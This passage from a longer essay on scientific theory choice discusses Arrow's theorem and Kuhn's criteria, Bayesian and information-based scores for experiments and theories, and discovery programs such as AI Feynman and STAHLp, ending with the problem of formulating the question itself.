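Multiplying scores is one way to combine criteria into a ranking that does not depend on the units of measurement. Suppose theory A scores 4 for accuracy and 3 for scope, and theory B scores 2 and 5. Adding the scores gives a tie at 7, but if scope were measured in units a tenth of the size, A would total 34 and B 52. Multiplying gives 12 for A and 10 for B, or 120 and 100 with the smaller units, so A ranks higher in both cases.

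In Bayesian inference, the two criteria are both probabilities, so they share a scale. The prior is how probable a theory was before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true. Multiplying them ranks the theories by how probable they are given the evidence.

| | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
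| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Theory 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Theory 2 comes first. Now suppose the priors were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the likelihoods 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35. The theories rank as before on both criteria, but the products are 0.24, 0.06 and 0.0175, so Theory 1 comes first. A rule that received only the two rankings could not distinguish these cases. The Bayesian rule avoids Arrow's result because it also uses the sizes of the priors and likelihoods. It avoids the trouble with the Borda count too, because leaving out Theory 3 and rescaling the other two priors to add up to 1 multiplies both remaining products by the same amount, which keeps their order. Statistical formulas that balance a model's fit against its complexity avoid Arrow's result in a similar way.

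Avoiding Arrow's impossibility result tends to bring back Kuhn's problem that there is no unique rule for weighing the criteria, as Okasha acknowledges. The four conditions don't require accuracy and scope to count equally. In the example with A and B, squaring accuracy before multiplying favours A by 48 to 20, while squaring scope instead favours B by 50 to 36. Changing the units doesn't alter the ranking under either rule, and there are infinitely many such rules between them.

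### Are such numbers available?

Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that scientists rarely have numbers like these. For example, biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA. A statistician can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but neither theory of the gene had any to count. Fruitfulness is even harder to measure. We can say that the oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but we can hardly say by how much.

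Even accuracy depends partly on convention. Statisticians often measure a model's error by summing the squares of its individual errors, but Stegenga points out that they could use fourth powers instead. Suppose one model's predictions are off by 2 units on each of three measurements, while another's are exact on two and off by 3 on the third. The second model has the smaller total error if we use squares (9 against 12), but the first does if we use fourth powers (48 against 81).

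In his reply, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) sees little real disagreement about how widely the escape applies, because he had said from the start that it works only in some cases. He does reject Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale before anyone can compare them, arguing that percentages are enough.

Stegenga also raises a more fundamental objection to the Bayesian example. Before they have a prior, scientists usually judge that one theory is simpler or has more scope than another, and those judgements help determine the theory's prior. Arrow's conditions apply to any rule that turns several such rankings into one probability, so the same problem arises in setting the prior. Okasha answers that he used the Bayesian case to illustrate how richer information helps, not to defend Kuhn's particular list of criteria.

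That is a fair answer to the charge that he changed the subject, but a scientist who wants to use the Bayesian rule still needs a prior. Arrow's theorem does not rule out judging the prior directly instead of computing it from rankings, but another scientist may judge it differently. With the likelihoods in the table, someone who gives the three theories priors of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 puts Theory 1 first instead of Theory 2. Both scientists multiply correctly, but they have different objective functions, as Kuhn said would happen.

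### Does the theorem apply to theories at all?

Michael Morreau's *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) rejects the condition of unrestricted domain. How well a theory fits the data depends on the data, which could have been different. But if Copernicus's system needs fewer circles than Ptolemy's, no observation could have made it need more. A rule for choosing between them therefore does not have to cover the impossible case where Ptolemy's is simpler in that sense.

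Morreau built a small model of science to show how much this matters. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, allowing ties, so with two criteria an unrestricted domain contains more than two billion combinations of rankings. In Morreau's model, only one ranking by simplicity is possible, and the ranking by fit depends on which of 511 possible data sets is observed. At most 511 combinations can therefore arise, which is far less variety than Arrow's proof requires.

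Okasha accepted the criticism but did not accept that it removed the threat. Mathematicians had already proved versions of Arrow's theorem that require much less variety in the rankings than the original. Nobody in the debate had shown whether any of these versions applied when the order on one criterion was fixed and the order on another could vary freely.

Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, builds on earlier work by two economists to show that the three remaining conditions can all hold together. Suppose that A is simpler than B, and B is simpler than C. One rule that meets the conditions always puts A first and then orders B and C by accuracy. Simplicity is not a dictator under this rule, because C can rank above the simpler B, and neither is accuracy, because A comes first however inaccurate it is.

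Few scientists would want that rule. Nguyen proved that every rule of this kind has a similar defect. Among any three theories, there is at least one pair that a single criterion always decides, however badly the winner does on the other criteria. Morreau was therefore right that Arrow's full impossibility does not follow, but a rule that uses only rankings still cannot balance the criteria for every pair.

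The rule in the last example treats pairs of theories differently, since the simpler theory always wins between A and B but not between B and C. Anyone who wanted one general rule for many theories would probably want it to treat all pairs alike, so that the same pattern of advantages always leads to the same verdict. Morreau also proved that, under this requirement, the impossibility returns for a varied enough set of theories, even though their order by simplicity is fixed. He constructed such a set with twelve theories in his model. He left open whether real sciences contain enough variety, and he saw no reason why simplicity should count for as much in ecology as in physics.

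### Many objectives and no neutral choice

The case for Kuhn's view is now stronger than the case for the view that no acceptable rule exists. The impossibility depends on using rankings alone, and scientists usually know at least roughly whether a difference is large or small. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) shows that they need only a little more than a ranking. The scientist grades each theory on each criterion, for instance as Very Good, Good, Fair or Bad, using the same grades throughout. Infinitely many rules then satisfy a set of conditions much like Arrow's. Adding a requirement that limits how far a mistaken grade can affect certain comparisons leaves only one rule, Majority Judgment. It ranks theories by their median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median.

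Boyer-Kassem applies this rule to an imagined astronomer around 1600. Ptolemy's system gets Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity. Copernicus's gets Good for accuracy, Bad for consistency and Very Good for simplicity. Both have a median of Good, and Ptolemy's system wins the tie-break because its other two grades are closer together. But if simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. The conditions determine how to combine the grades once the weights are fixed, but not what the weights should be. The method also assumes that a Good for simplicity is worth the same as a Good for accuracy, which is the kind of comparison Stegenga doubts.

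Evidence can sometimes help set the weights. If simple models have predicted better than complicated ones in some field, that is a reason to value simplicity there. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling such criteria "values", because the word suggests that scientists are free to choose them. But this kind of evidence supports simplicity only as a means to accurate prediction. If someone values accuracy and scope each for its own sake, the evidence does not help them decide how much accuracy to give up for a theory that covers more.

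Scientists who weight the criteria differently can still agree. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* points out that they will all choose a theory that is best on every criterion, and gives Newton's physics against its Cartesian rival as an example. A theory that is worse than another on every criterion ranks below it under every acceptable weighting, so a search can discard many candidates before anyone has settled the weights. The nickel chemists' best trade-offs are the recipes left after discarding candidates in this way.

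Science might not benefit from a neutral objective. Kuhn thought that disagreement about how to weight the criteria spreads the risk of backing the wrong theory, because scientists then work on different theories. If every astronomer after Copernicus had used weights that ranked Ptolemy's system first, none would have had a reason to work on the Copernican one. Kepler already preferred the Copernican system on other grounds when he revised it and made it more accurate than Ptolemy's.

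## Formulas that score experiments and theories

Scientists who disagree about how to weight accuracy and simplicity in general can still agree on a formula for a particular task. Some formulas score an experiment by the result researchers hope for, or by what they would learn from it. Others score a theory by how well it fits the data relative to its complexity.

### Scoring an experiment by its outcome

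Bayesian optimisation uses the objective function f(x) = r(x, M(x)), where r is the value people place on the outcome of doing x. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a search for antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise and bind intruders. *AntBO* (Khan, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) searched for the best version of one loop at the antibody's tip, which largely determines what the antibody binds to. Each candidate is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 natural kinds, so even a loop of 11 amino acids has 20¹¹, or about 205 trillion, candidates. The evaluator was a simulator that computes the binding energy between a loop and its target. Lower energy means stronger binding, so the objective function is the energy with its sign reversed. Three constraints exclude loops that would be hard to turn into a drug: the net charge must lie between −2 and 2, no amino acid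 may occur more than five times, and the chain must not contain a pattern to which cells attach sugars.

As in the nickel search, a statistical model, called the surrogate, gives each untried loop x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It relies on the assumption that similar loops bind similarly, and one version of the program measured similarity by comparing two loops position by position. Yu and colleagues give several acquisition functions for choosing the next x from these two figures, including these:

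- Upper confidence bound: μ(x) + βσ(x), where the user chooses β.
- Probability of improvement: the probability that x will beat the best score so far.
- Expected improvement: the average amount by which x will beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

These formulas can rank experiments differently. Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70 per cent. Recipe A has a 90 per cent chance of yielding 72 and otherwise yields 60. Recipe B has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 90 and otherwise yields 50. A has the higher probability of improvement, 0.9 against 0.2. B has the higher expected improvement, 4 points (0.2 × 20) against 1.8 (0.9 × 2). The upper confidence bound is higher for A if β is 0.5 and for B if β is 2. So two chemists who both want a high yield can disagree about which recipe to try next.

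Khan and colleagues compared their designs with 6.9 million loops from real antibodies, which they scored with the same simulator. On 12 targets of medical interest, their program needed about 38 designs to beat a loop from the top 0.1 per cent of that collection, and about 100 to beat the best one. The search was very efficient, but the binding strengths were all simulated. A loop that binds strongly may also be unstable or toxic, and the three constraints exclude only some such loops.

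For research that aims only at explanation, Yu and colleagues' constant r gives every experiment the same score. Another choice of r would not help, because r depends only on what the experimenter did and what happened. Someone who repeats a run and gets the same result usually learns less the second time, but r would be the same both times. Elsewhere in the tutorial, Yu and colleagues let the score depend on the whole record of data, using measures such as the reduction in uncertainty. Such a score is a second objective function, and purely explanatory research has to rely on it alone to rank experiments.

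### Scoring an experiment by what it would teach

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a function in 1956, for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He took his measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

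Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one hypothesis is certain. The information gained from a result is the entropy before the experiment minus the entropy after it. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the experimenter calculates the expected information gain, which is the average gain over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the nickel chemists had thought it equally likely that the precatalyst works alone and that it needs the ligand, and that a run without ligand has a 0.9 probability of keeping its yield if the precatalyst works alone and a 0.1 probability if it does not. If the yield holds up, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the precatalyst works alone from 0.5 to 0.9. If the yield collapses, that probability falls to 0.1. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the expected information gain is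 0.53 bits. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would fall only to 0.97, a gain of 0.03 bits. The chemists would need at least 19 runs of this weaker experiment to expect as much information as from one run of the stronger one.

Expected information gain therefore gives a reason for the run without ligand, which offered little hope of a higher yield. The expected gain depends on what the chemist already believes. If the chemist is 90 per cent sure that the precatalyst works alone, the stronger experiment has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. If the yield then collapses, their confidence falls to 50 per cent and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so Lindley's subtraction gives a loss of 0.53 bits for the most surprising result.

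The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead measures how far a result moves the probabilities, whether or not they end up more certain. For the collapse, it is 0.74 bits. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the two measures have the same average over all possible results. Using either average to choose an experiment therefore leads to the same choice, and the measures differ only in how they score individual results.

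According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley did not base his criterion on decision theory, and José Bernardo later supplied that basis. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), Bernardo noted that scientists rarely have a clear idea of what their results are worth, so he treated the scientist's report of probabilities as the decision. If a report's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true hypothesis, honest reports score best on average. In the example with equally likely hypotheses, an honest report scores −1 before the run without ligand and an average of −0.47 after it. The difference is again 0.53. Expected information gain is thus a sensible objective for someone who wants to assign good probabilities to a given list of hypotheses.

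Choosing one experiment at a time by this score can still go wrong. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether two genes carry the same variant, and each gene independently has one of two equally likely variants. Testing either gene alone has an expected gain of 0 bits, so a program that scores only the next experiment would rate each test as worthless, even though testing both gives 1 bit. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer programs that avoid this by learning, before the experiments begin, a rule for choosing the whole sequence.

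### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

To calculate expected information gain, someone has to supply the hypotheses, their probabilities, and the probability of each result under each hypothesis. A hypothesis that nobody listed adds nothing to the score, even if it is true.

Rainforth and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who assumes a relationship is a straight line. The most informative measurements for finding the line's slope and height are always at the two ends of the range. A chemist who assumed yield changes in a straight line between 20 and 100 degrees would therefore run every reaction at 20 or 100, and would never discover a peak at 60.

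*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem can arise with only two experiments. The first measures an unknown quantity θ. For the second, the model predicts an average result of 0 whatever θ is. The second experiment has an expected information gain of zero, because no result could change the model's estimate of θ. A program that maximises information about θ one step at a time therefore always repeats the first experiment. If the true average in the second experiment is not 0, the model is wrong, but the program never collects the data that would show it.

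One response is to plan for a model that may be wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats design as a game against nature, which may choose the least informative process within a set distance of the assumed model. Someone has to decide in advance how wrong the model might be, because without a limit nature could always choose a process whose results are unrelated to θ, and every experiment would score zero.

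Ma and colleagues' program instead proposes a change to the model together with an experiment to test whether the change is necessary. It drops the old model only when the probability an alternative gave the results in advance is much higher than the probability any single setting of the old model gives them afterwards. For example, to keep the total risk of rejecting a correct model below 5 per cent, the ratio of these probabilities must reach 40 before the program drops the first model. On 400 simulated systems, with at most 32 experiments each, the program found the exact mechanism in 89.5 per cent of cases, while the strongest competing method found it in 79.5 per cent. The program builds its changes from a fixed set of components. In another test, where the true mechanism required a component outside this set, the program detected that something was missing in 88 per cent of cases but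 could not supply the component.

### Scoring a theory by fit and complexity

A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any data, so a score for theories usually includes a penalty for complexity. The best-known example is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Written so that higher is better, it is

ln L − (k/2) ln n,

where n is the number of measurements, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting parameters. Statisticians usually multiply this by −2 and look for the lowest value.

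Suppose we fit a straight line and a cubic curve to 100 measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. The line has two parameters and the cubic has four, so Schwarz's formula subtracts an extra ln 100, or about 4.6, from the cubic's score. To score higher than the line, the cubic must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 9 per cent. Another common formula, the Akaike information criterion, is ln L − k. It subtracts only an extra 2, so a reduction of 4 per cent is enough. If the cubic reduces the squared errors by 6 per cent, it scores higher than the line on Akaike's formula but lower on Schwarz's.

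Akaike's formula estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, while Schwarz's approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all its parameter settings. This average is the likelihood that the Bayesian rule multiplies by the prior, and the approximation is good in large samples. However, both formulas measure complexity only by counting parameters. A wave y = a sin(bx) has two parameters, like a straight line, but with a large enough b it can pass close to almost any scatter of points between its peaks and troughs.

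Description length, a more general measure, is the number of bits needed to state a theory plus the number needed to state the data with the theory's help. Suppose a coin comes up heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss separately takes 1,000 bits. Stating first that there were 900 heads takes about 10 bits, and a code with short entries for runs of heads can then record the sequence in about 469 more. The theory that the coin is biased therefore saves over 500 bits. If a coin comes up heads 6 times in 10, the same method takes about 13 bits instead of 10, so the theory of a biased coin is not worth stating.

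Description length can compare theories of very different kinds, but it depends on the language the theories are written in. It also does not measure whether a theory explains the data or only abbreviates them, and whether compression amounts to understanding is a separate question.

### Searching through formulas

Scores like these can also guide an automated search for equations. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas from measured variables, constants, arithmetic operations and functions such as sine. It scores the formulas against the data, keeps the better ones, and alters and recombines them to create new ones. Unlike ordinary curve fitting, which adjusts the numbers in a given equation, symbolic regression also searches for the form of the equation.

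AI Feynman, a program by the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, takes a table of measurements with their physical units and returns a formula for one of the columns. Battleday and Gershman describe a test in which the table gives the gravitational force between two objects, their masses, their six position coordinates and Newton's constant G. The program first uses the units to reduce the number of variables. It then uses a neural network to find that the force depends on the positions only through their differences. Finally, it splits the problem into factors, fits polynomials to them and arrives at Newton's law of gravitation.

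Its objective function is a pass-or-fail test of whether a formula's error is below a threshold. As a final check, the researchers test whether the formula is algebraically identical to the true law, which they can do only if they already know that law. Battleday and Gershman also note that Udrescu and Tegmark based the program's steps on features that known laws of physics share, such as symmetry and low powers of the variables. This makes the search much faster, but a law without those features would be hard for the program to find. The table already contained G and the other right variables, and supplying those is a separate part of the work.

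Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson had a harder task, because they wanted a program to find conserved quantities, such as energy, without being told which column to predict. BACON recorded any constant column as a law, but once a program can build arbitrary formulas, scoring them by constancy gives high scores to worthless ones. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) point out in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* that sin²x + cos²x is constant for any data. Formulas such as 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) are nearly constant if x stays small.

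They therefore added a criterion: the formula must also predict how the variables change relative to each other. Take a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity v, in units where x² + v² is conserved. If a formula f(x, v) stays constant as the weight moves, calculus gives

dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x),

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. For f = x² + v², the right-hand side is −v/x. When x is 0.6 and v is 0.8, the formula predicts that x changes by −1.33 for each unit change in v, and the measured motion agrees. The incorrect formula x² + 2v² predicts −2.67. For sin²x + cos²x, both rates are zero, so it predicts nothing. The nearly constant formula does not contain v and predicts 0, which is wrong.

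Schmidt and Lipson filmed weights on springs and swinging pendulums, and their program recovered known laws from the tracked motion. The hardest case was a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, whose motion can be chaotic. The program found the formula for its energy after about 30 hours on 32 processors. Starting with pieces of the laws for simpler systems cut the time to 7 or 8 hours. When all the data came from fast, chaotic motion, the program instead returned conservation of angular momentum, which is simpler but only approximately true because it leaves out gravity.

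Schmidt and Lipson's program returned about ten equations, each the most accurate of its size, and they chose one by hand rather than fixing a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Accuracy usually jumped at a certain size and then barely improved, and in all their experiments the equation at the jump was an exact law. But they already knew these laws, so they could confirm the choice, which nobody could do for an unknown system. An equation's size also depended on the functions and operations available to the program. Without sine and cosine, it approximated the single pendulum's energy with powers of the angle.

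Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argue that the published score does not work for systems with more than two variables. For a pair of variables x and y, the score compares the measured dx/dy with a ratio A/B. They read the paper's supplement as defining these as

A = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy),
B = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

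Multiplying B by dx/dy gives A. The ratio A/B therefore equals dx/dy for every formula f, right or wrong. All formulas get the same score, so a search guided by this score would be no better than chance.

Since the program did find laws, Hillar and Sommer suppose that it used a different score, with ordinary rates of change like those in the spring example. They argue that this score has physics built into it, contrary to Schmidt and Lipson's statement that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. The objection is weak for one position and one velocity, because the spring's equation follows from f being constant by calculus alone. It is stronger for a double pendulum, where f is constant as long as the contributions of all the variables add up to zero, but the score requires those of a single pair to cancel by themselves. Hamilton's equations, which are laws of mechanics, give a reason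 to expect such cancellation.

Hillar and Sommer first circulated the criticism in 2009, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal that year. *Science* declined to publish the criticism. Hillar and Sommer propose putting more physics into the score by testing Hamilton's equations directly. This singles out the energy formula, whereas the score they attribute to Schmidt and Lipson also accepts the square of the energy, which is conserved too. However, the new score works only where Hamilton's equations hold. The original method also has difficulty with noise. *A Review of Data-Driven Discovery for Dynamic Systems* (2022) notes that the method's robustness depends on how researchers estimate rates of change from the measurements.

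### Levi's score for accepting an answer

None of these scores determines when the evidence is good enough to accept a theory. A scientist who cared only about avoiding error would accept only what is certain, and would learn very little. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore proposed an epistemic utility in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), a score that rewards an accepted answer for being true and for being informative.

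Levi starts with a list of n theories, exactly one of which is true. An answer can name one theory or leave several open, as in "Theory 2 or Theory 3". If an answer leaves m theories open, accepting it scores 1 − q(m/n) if it is true and −q(m/n) if it is false. With P as the probability that the answer is true, the expected score is

P − q(m/n).

The number q lies between 0 and 1 and measures boldness. A higher q penalises vague answers more heavily. Because q is at most 1, no false answer can score higher than a true one.

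The three theories in the earlier Bayesian example had products of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.06. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give probabilities of about 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. The best answer then depends on q:

| Answer | Probability | Score if q = 1 | Score if q = 0.7 | Score if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 2 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Theory 2 or 3 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

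A bold scientist accepts Theory 2, a more cautious one rules out only Theory 1, and the most cautious suspends judgement. The three scientists agree on the evidence and on every probability. The general rule is to reject each theory whose probability is below q/n.

The formula makes the disagreement precise but does not settle it, because the evidence does not determine q. The result also depends on how people divide the list. If someone splits Theory 1 into two versions with a probability of 0.11 each, there are four theories, and the bold scientist's threshold for rejection falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Theory 3, at 0.26, is no longer rejected, so the best answer changes from "Theory 2" to "Theory 2 or 3", although nobody has learned anything about either of them. Levi replies that the list should contain the possible answers to the question being investigated. Someone who does not care which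 version of Theory 1 is true should therefore not split it.

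## Where the problem comes from, and programs that revise their own objectives

Levi's reply takes the question under investigation as given. The other formulas also depend on choices made beforehand. Expected information gain needs a list of hypotheses, and AI Feynman needs a table with the right columns. Battleday and Gershman call making such choices, or problem formulation, the "hard problem" of science, and the work that remains afterwards the "easy problem".

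"Easy" describes the form of the problem, not the effort needed to solve it. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence took a great deal of work, but the engineers knew from the start what went in, what should come out, and how to measure the error. Battleday and Gershman doubt that Einstein or Mendeleev was unusually good at solving problems already defined in this way. They think great scientists are mostly "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

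They split problem formulation into two tasks, deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding which constraints existing knowledge puts on it. Scientists can then search for the best theory, but they rarely get through this in one pass. They go back and change the problem if a theory turns out to contradict itself or to cover more than anyone intended, or if no theory covers all the chosen phenomena.

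AlphaFold2, a program for predicting protein shapes, came out of such a change. Biologists had wanted to know both how a chain of amino acids folds and what shape it ends in. The program's developers set out to predict only the final shape. This let them use large databases of related proteins, which contain a lot of information about shapes but not obviously any about the folding process. The typical error fell from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, precise enough for biologists to use. But the program has no model of how proteins fold, and it is weak at predicting the effects of new mutations. Optimising a score for the original problem could not have led to this change, because a program that ignores the folding process fails the original problem.

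### What STAHLp was given

The best test of whether a program can do this kind of work is a case where the formulation changed and somebody tried to reproduce the discovery. Rose and Langley (1986), in *Chemical Discovery as Belief Revision*, describe STAHLp, a program named after Georg Ernst Stahl, the chemist who proposed phlogiston. Its input is a list of reactions, each giving the substances present before and after. Its output is a list of compounds and their components. It has three main rules:

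- Substitute: replace a substance with its components.
- Reduce: if a substance is on both sides of a reaction, remove it.
- Infer components: if A and B combine to form C, or C breaks down into A and B, then C consists of A and B.

Suppose charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash, and iron calx (now called iron oxide) reacts with charcoal to give iron and ash. Substituting for charcoal gives calx + phlogiston + ash → iron + ash. Removing the ash from both sides leaves calx + phlogiston → iron, so iron consists of calx and phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists drew this conclusion, and it follows from the premises, although modern chemists hold roughly the reverse.

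For the discovery of oxygen, Rose and Langley gave the program two reactions. In the first, which comes from Stahl's theory, mercury turns into its calx and gives off phlogiston. In the second, which Joseph Priestley observed in the 1770s, heated calx gives mercury and a colourless gas:

mercury → calx + phlogiston
calx → mercury + oxygen

Substituting for mercury in the second reaction gives calx → calx + phlogiston + oxygen. Removing the calx leaves phlogiston and oxygen coming from nothing. The program treats this as a sign that some of its input is wrong, and looks for repairs. A repair can add a substance that the observer missed or delete one that the observer only imagined. There are four:

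| Repair | Reaction after the repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Priestley missed some phlogiston and oxygen in the calx | calx + phlogiston + oxygen → mercury + oxygen | 1 |
| Priestley missed some phlogiston and imagined the oxygen | calx + phlogiston → mercury | 1 |
| Stahl missed the oxygen and imagined the phlogiston | mercury + oxygen → calx | 2 |
| Stahl imagined the phlogiston and Priestley the oxygen | mercury → calx, and calx → mercury | 2 |

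The third repair is Lavoisier's theory. For each repair, the program counts the important conclusions that rest on the reactions it changes, including the contradiction, and it prefers the repair with the lowest count. Changing Stahl's reaction gives a higher count because the program has already concluded from that reaction that mercury is a compound. The program therefore picks one of the first two repairs at random and keeps phlogiston. Battleday and Gershman write that it picks the third, but Rose and Langley's figures rule that out, and they say that their system "does not account for 'revolutionary science.'"

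The name "oxygen" was already in STAHLp's input, so the program did not infer that oxygen exists. It did generate Lavoisier's reaction as a candidate, but its objective function ranked that candidate below two others. More experience would have made this worse, because every further conclusion that rested on Stahl's reaction would have counted against changing it. This is a fairly realistic model of chemists at the time. Many of them kept defending phlogiston after the discovery of oxygen, according to the SHiPS Resource Center, a teaching site on the history of science.

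Rose and Langley suggested a better objective. The program would keep the repairs it had rejected, count how often each of them would also have resolved a later contradiction, and adopt one when its count exceeded the support for the existing belief. This might well have led the program to oxygen eventually. But Rose and Langley thought of it by looking at where the program had failed, and the program could not do that itself.

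Given reactions written in Lavoisier's own terms, the program did much better and worked out, as he had, that lead calx consists of lead and oxygen. Zytkow and Simon (1986), in *A Theory of Historical Discovery*, report similar results for STAHL, the program from which STAHLp descends, and conclude that the same kinds of reasoning account for several historical achievements, including Lavoisier's theory. These results are good evidence about how chemists reasoned once they had the new concepts, but poor evidence about how they got them. Besides five observed reactions, STAHL needed an unobserved premise, that oxygen gas consists of an "oxygen principle" and caloric, the supposed substance of heat.

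### What Lavoisier had to change first

Chemists knew that lead gains weight when heated slowly in air. This was hard to explain with the phlogiston theory, in which the metal loses something. Lavoisier proposed that the metal takes something up from the air, but two features of chemistry were obstacles to this explanation.

Most chemists on the European continent did not think of air as a substance with chemical properties that could become part of a compound. To them, "mercury + oxygen → calx" was an ill-formed candidate rather than an unlikely one. They also weighed solids and liquids before and after a reaction but did not routinely measure the surrounding gas. The total weights they recorded before and after therefore seldom matched, but this did not worry them much, because many of them believed that a substance could dissipate into nothing.

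Lavoisier counted air as a chemical substance and measured the volumes of gas that reactions absorbed or released. Multiplying a gas's volume by its density gives its weight. In modern figures, heating 217 grams of mercury calx leaves 201 grams of mercury, so a chemist who weighs only solids and liquids finds 16 grams missing. The gas released accounts for the difference, since it fills about 12 litres and weighs 1.33 grams per litre.

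When his figures disagreed, Lavoisier concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities. Measuring them required new equipment, and the results showed that the atmosphere was a mixture. He redefined an element as whatever the instruments of the day could isolate, so earth, water, air and fire no longer counted as elements.

Lavoisier's requirement that the weights balance is itself an objective, and it reverses STAHLp's ranking. The repair "calx + phlogiston → mercury" balances only if phlogiston weighs minus 16 grams, while "mercury + oxygen → calx" balances as it stands, with 201 + 16 = 217. STAHLp cannot make this comparison, because its rules record whether a substance is present but not how much. Rose and Langley had a good reason for that design, since they were modelling chemists who reasoned in the same way. But as a result, the program cannot represent the evidence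 that counted most against phlogiston.

Even with the new formulation, the choice was not automatic. Battleday and Gershman note that the evidence for weight gain in metals other than lead was often inconclusive or negative, and that STAHLp's programmers had picked two facts from a large, inconsistent collection. Lavoisier's accounts of acidity and caloric also had problems that his contemporaries recognised.

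### Maxwell's field and the charge of hindsight

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell changed his problem more often than Lavoisier did. In the mid-nineteenth century he set out to explain Michael Faraday's observations of magnets and the currents they induce, and deliberately left out the rest of electrical science, which was in disorder. He first described Faraday's "lines of force" mathematically, as stresses in a continuous medium, and then imagined the medium as full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like idle wheels between gears.

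The particles turned out to be a good model of an electric current if Maxwell let them move along a conductor. So he added currents to the phenomena he wanted to explain, and later static electricity and the polarisation of light. The set of phenomena and the model grew together, and the result was the concept of the electromagnetic field. When Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024, nobody had proposed a program that reproduced this process. A program like AI Feynman would have needed columns in its input data for quantities that Maxwell arrived at only by doing the work. Battleday and Gershman compare this to giving a mathematician the symbol *i*, the square root of minus one, before asking for a general method of solving polynomial equations.

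Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) had made the same complaint about the earlier discovery programs. Kepler had many kinds of data, which he could read in many ways, whereas BACON received two tidy columns. Its programmers already knew the law it was meant to find, so they knew which columns mattered.

One possible answer is to add a second program that turns raw observations into the right table and passes it to BACON. Chalmers and colleagues argue that such a program is impossible even in principle, because how people represent a situation cannot be separated from the rest of their thinking. The oxygen case partly supports them, since whether a table of reactions should have a column for air depends on which theories the chemist is prepared to consider. But this shows only that the table must be open to revision during the search. That rules out a program that prepares the table once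 and for all, but not two programs that pass tables and theories back and forth.

### Is formulating a problem another search?

Simon thought that formulating a problem was another search, through possible ways of setting the problem up, and needed no special kind of thought. In *The Search for Regularity*, Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), including Simon, accordingly treat discovery as several searches rather than one, and include methods for postulating new properties, as BACON did with inertial mass. In *Theory Formation by Abduction*, O'Rorke et al. (1989) later showed that some of Lavoisier's insights in the Chemical Revolution can be treated as a search for an explanation of an anomaly, starting from relatively solid basic principles.

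This reply has merit. Once someone has listed the ways of setting up the problem of burning, a program could try recording which substances are present, weighing the solids and liquids, or weighing the gases too. It is harder to say how the program should choose between them.

Suppose the program selects the formulation under which its best theory scores highest. If a theory only has to get the list of substances right, the phlogiston theory scores perfectly after one simple repair, whereas even the oxygen theory falls slightly short if it has to get the weights right, because eighteenth-century measurements contained errors. The program would therefore pick the least demanding formulation. To prevent this, someone has to add another standard, such as a preference for problems whose solutions rule out more, but there are alternatives to that standard too.

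So choosing a function to score theories requires a second function, and choosing the second requires a third. Zhang and colleagues, who hold that discovery is optimisation, acknowledge that optimising the objective "simply pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level".

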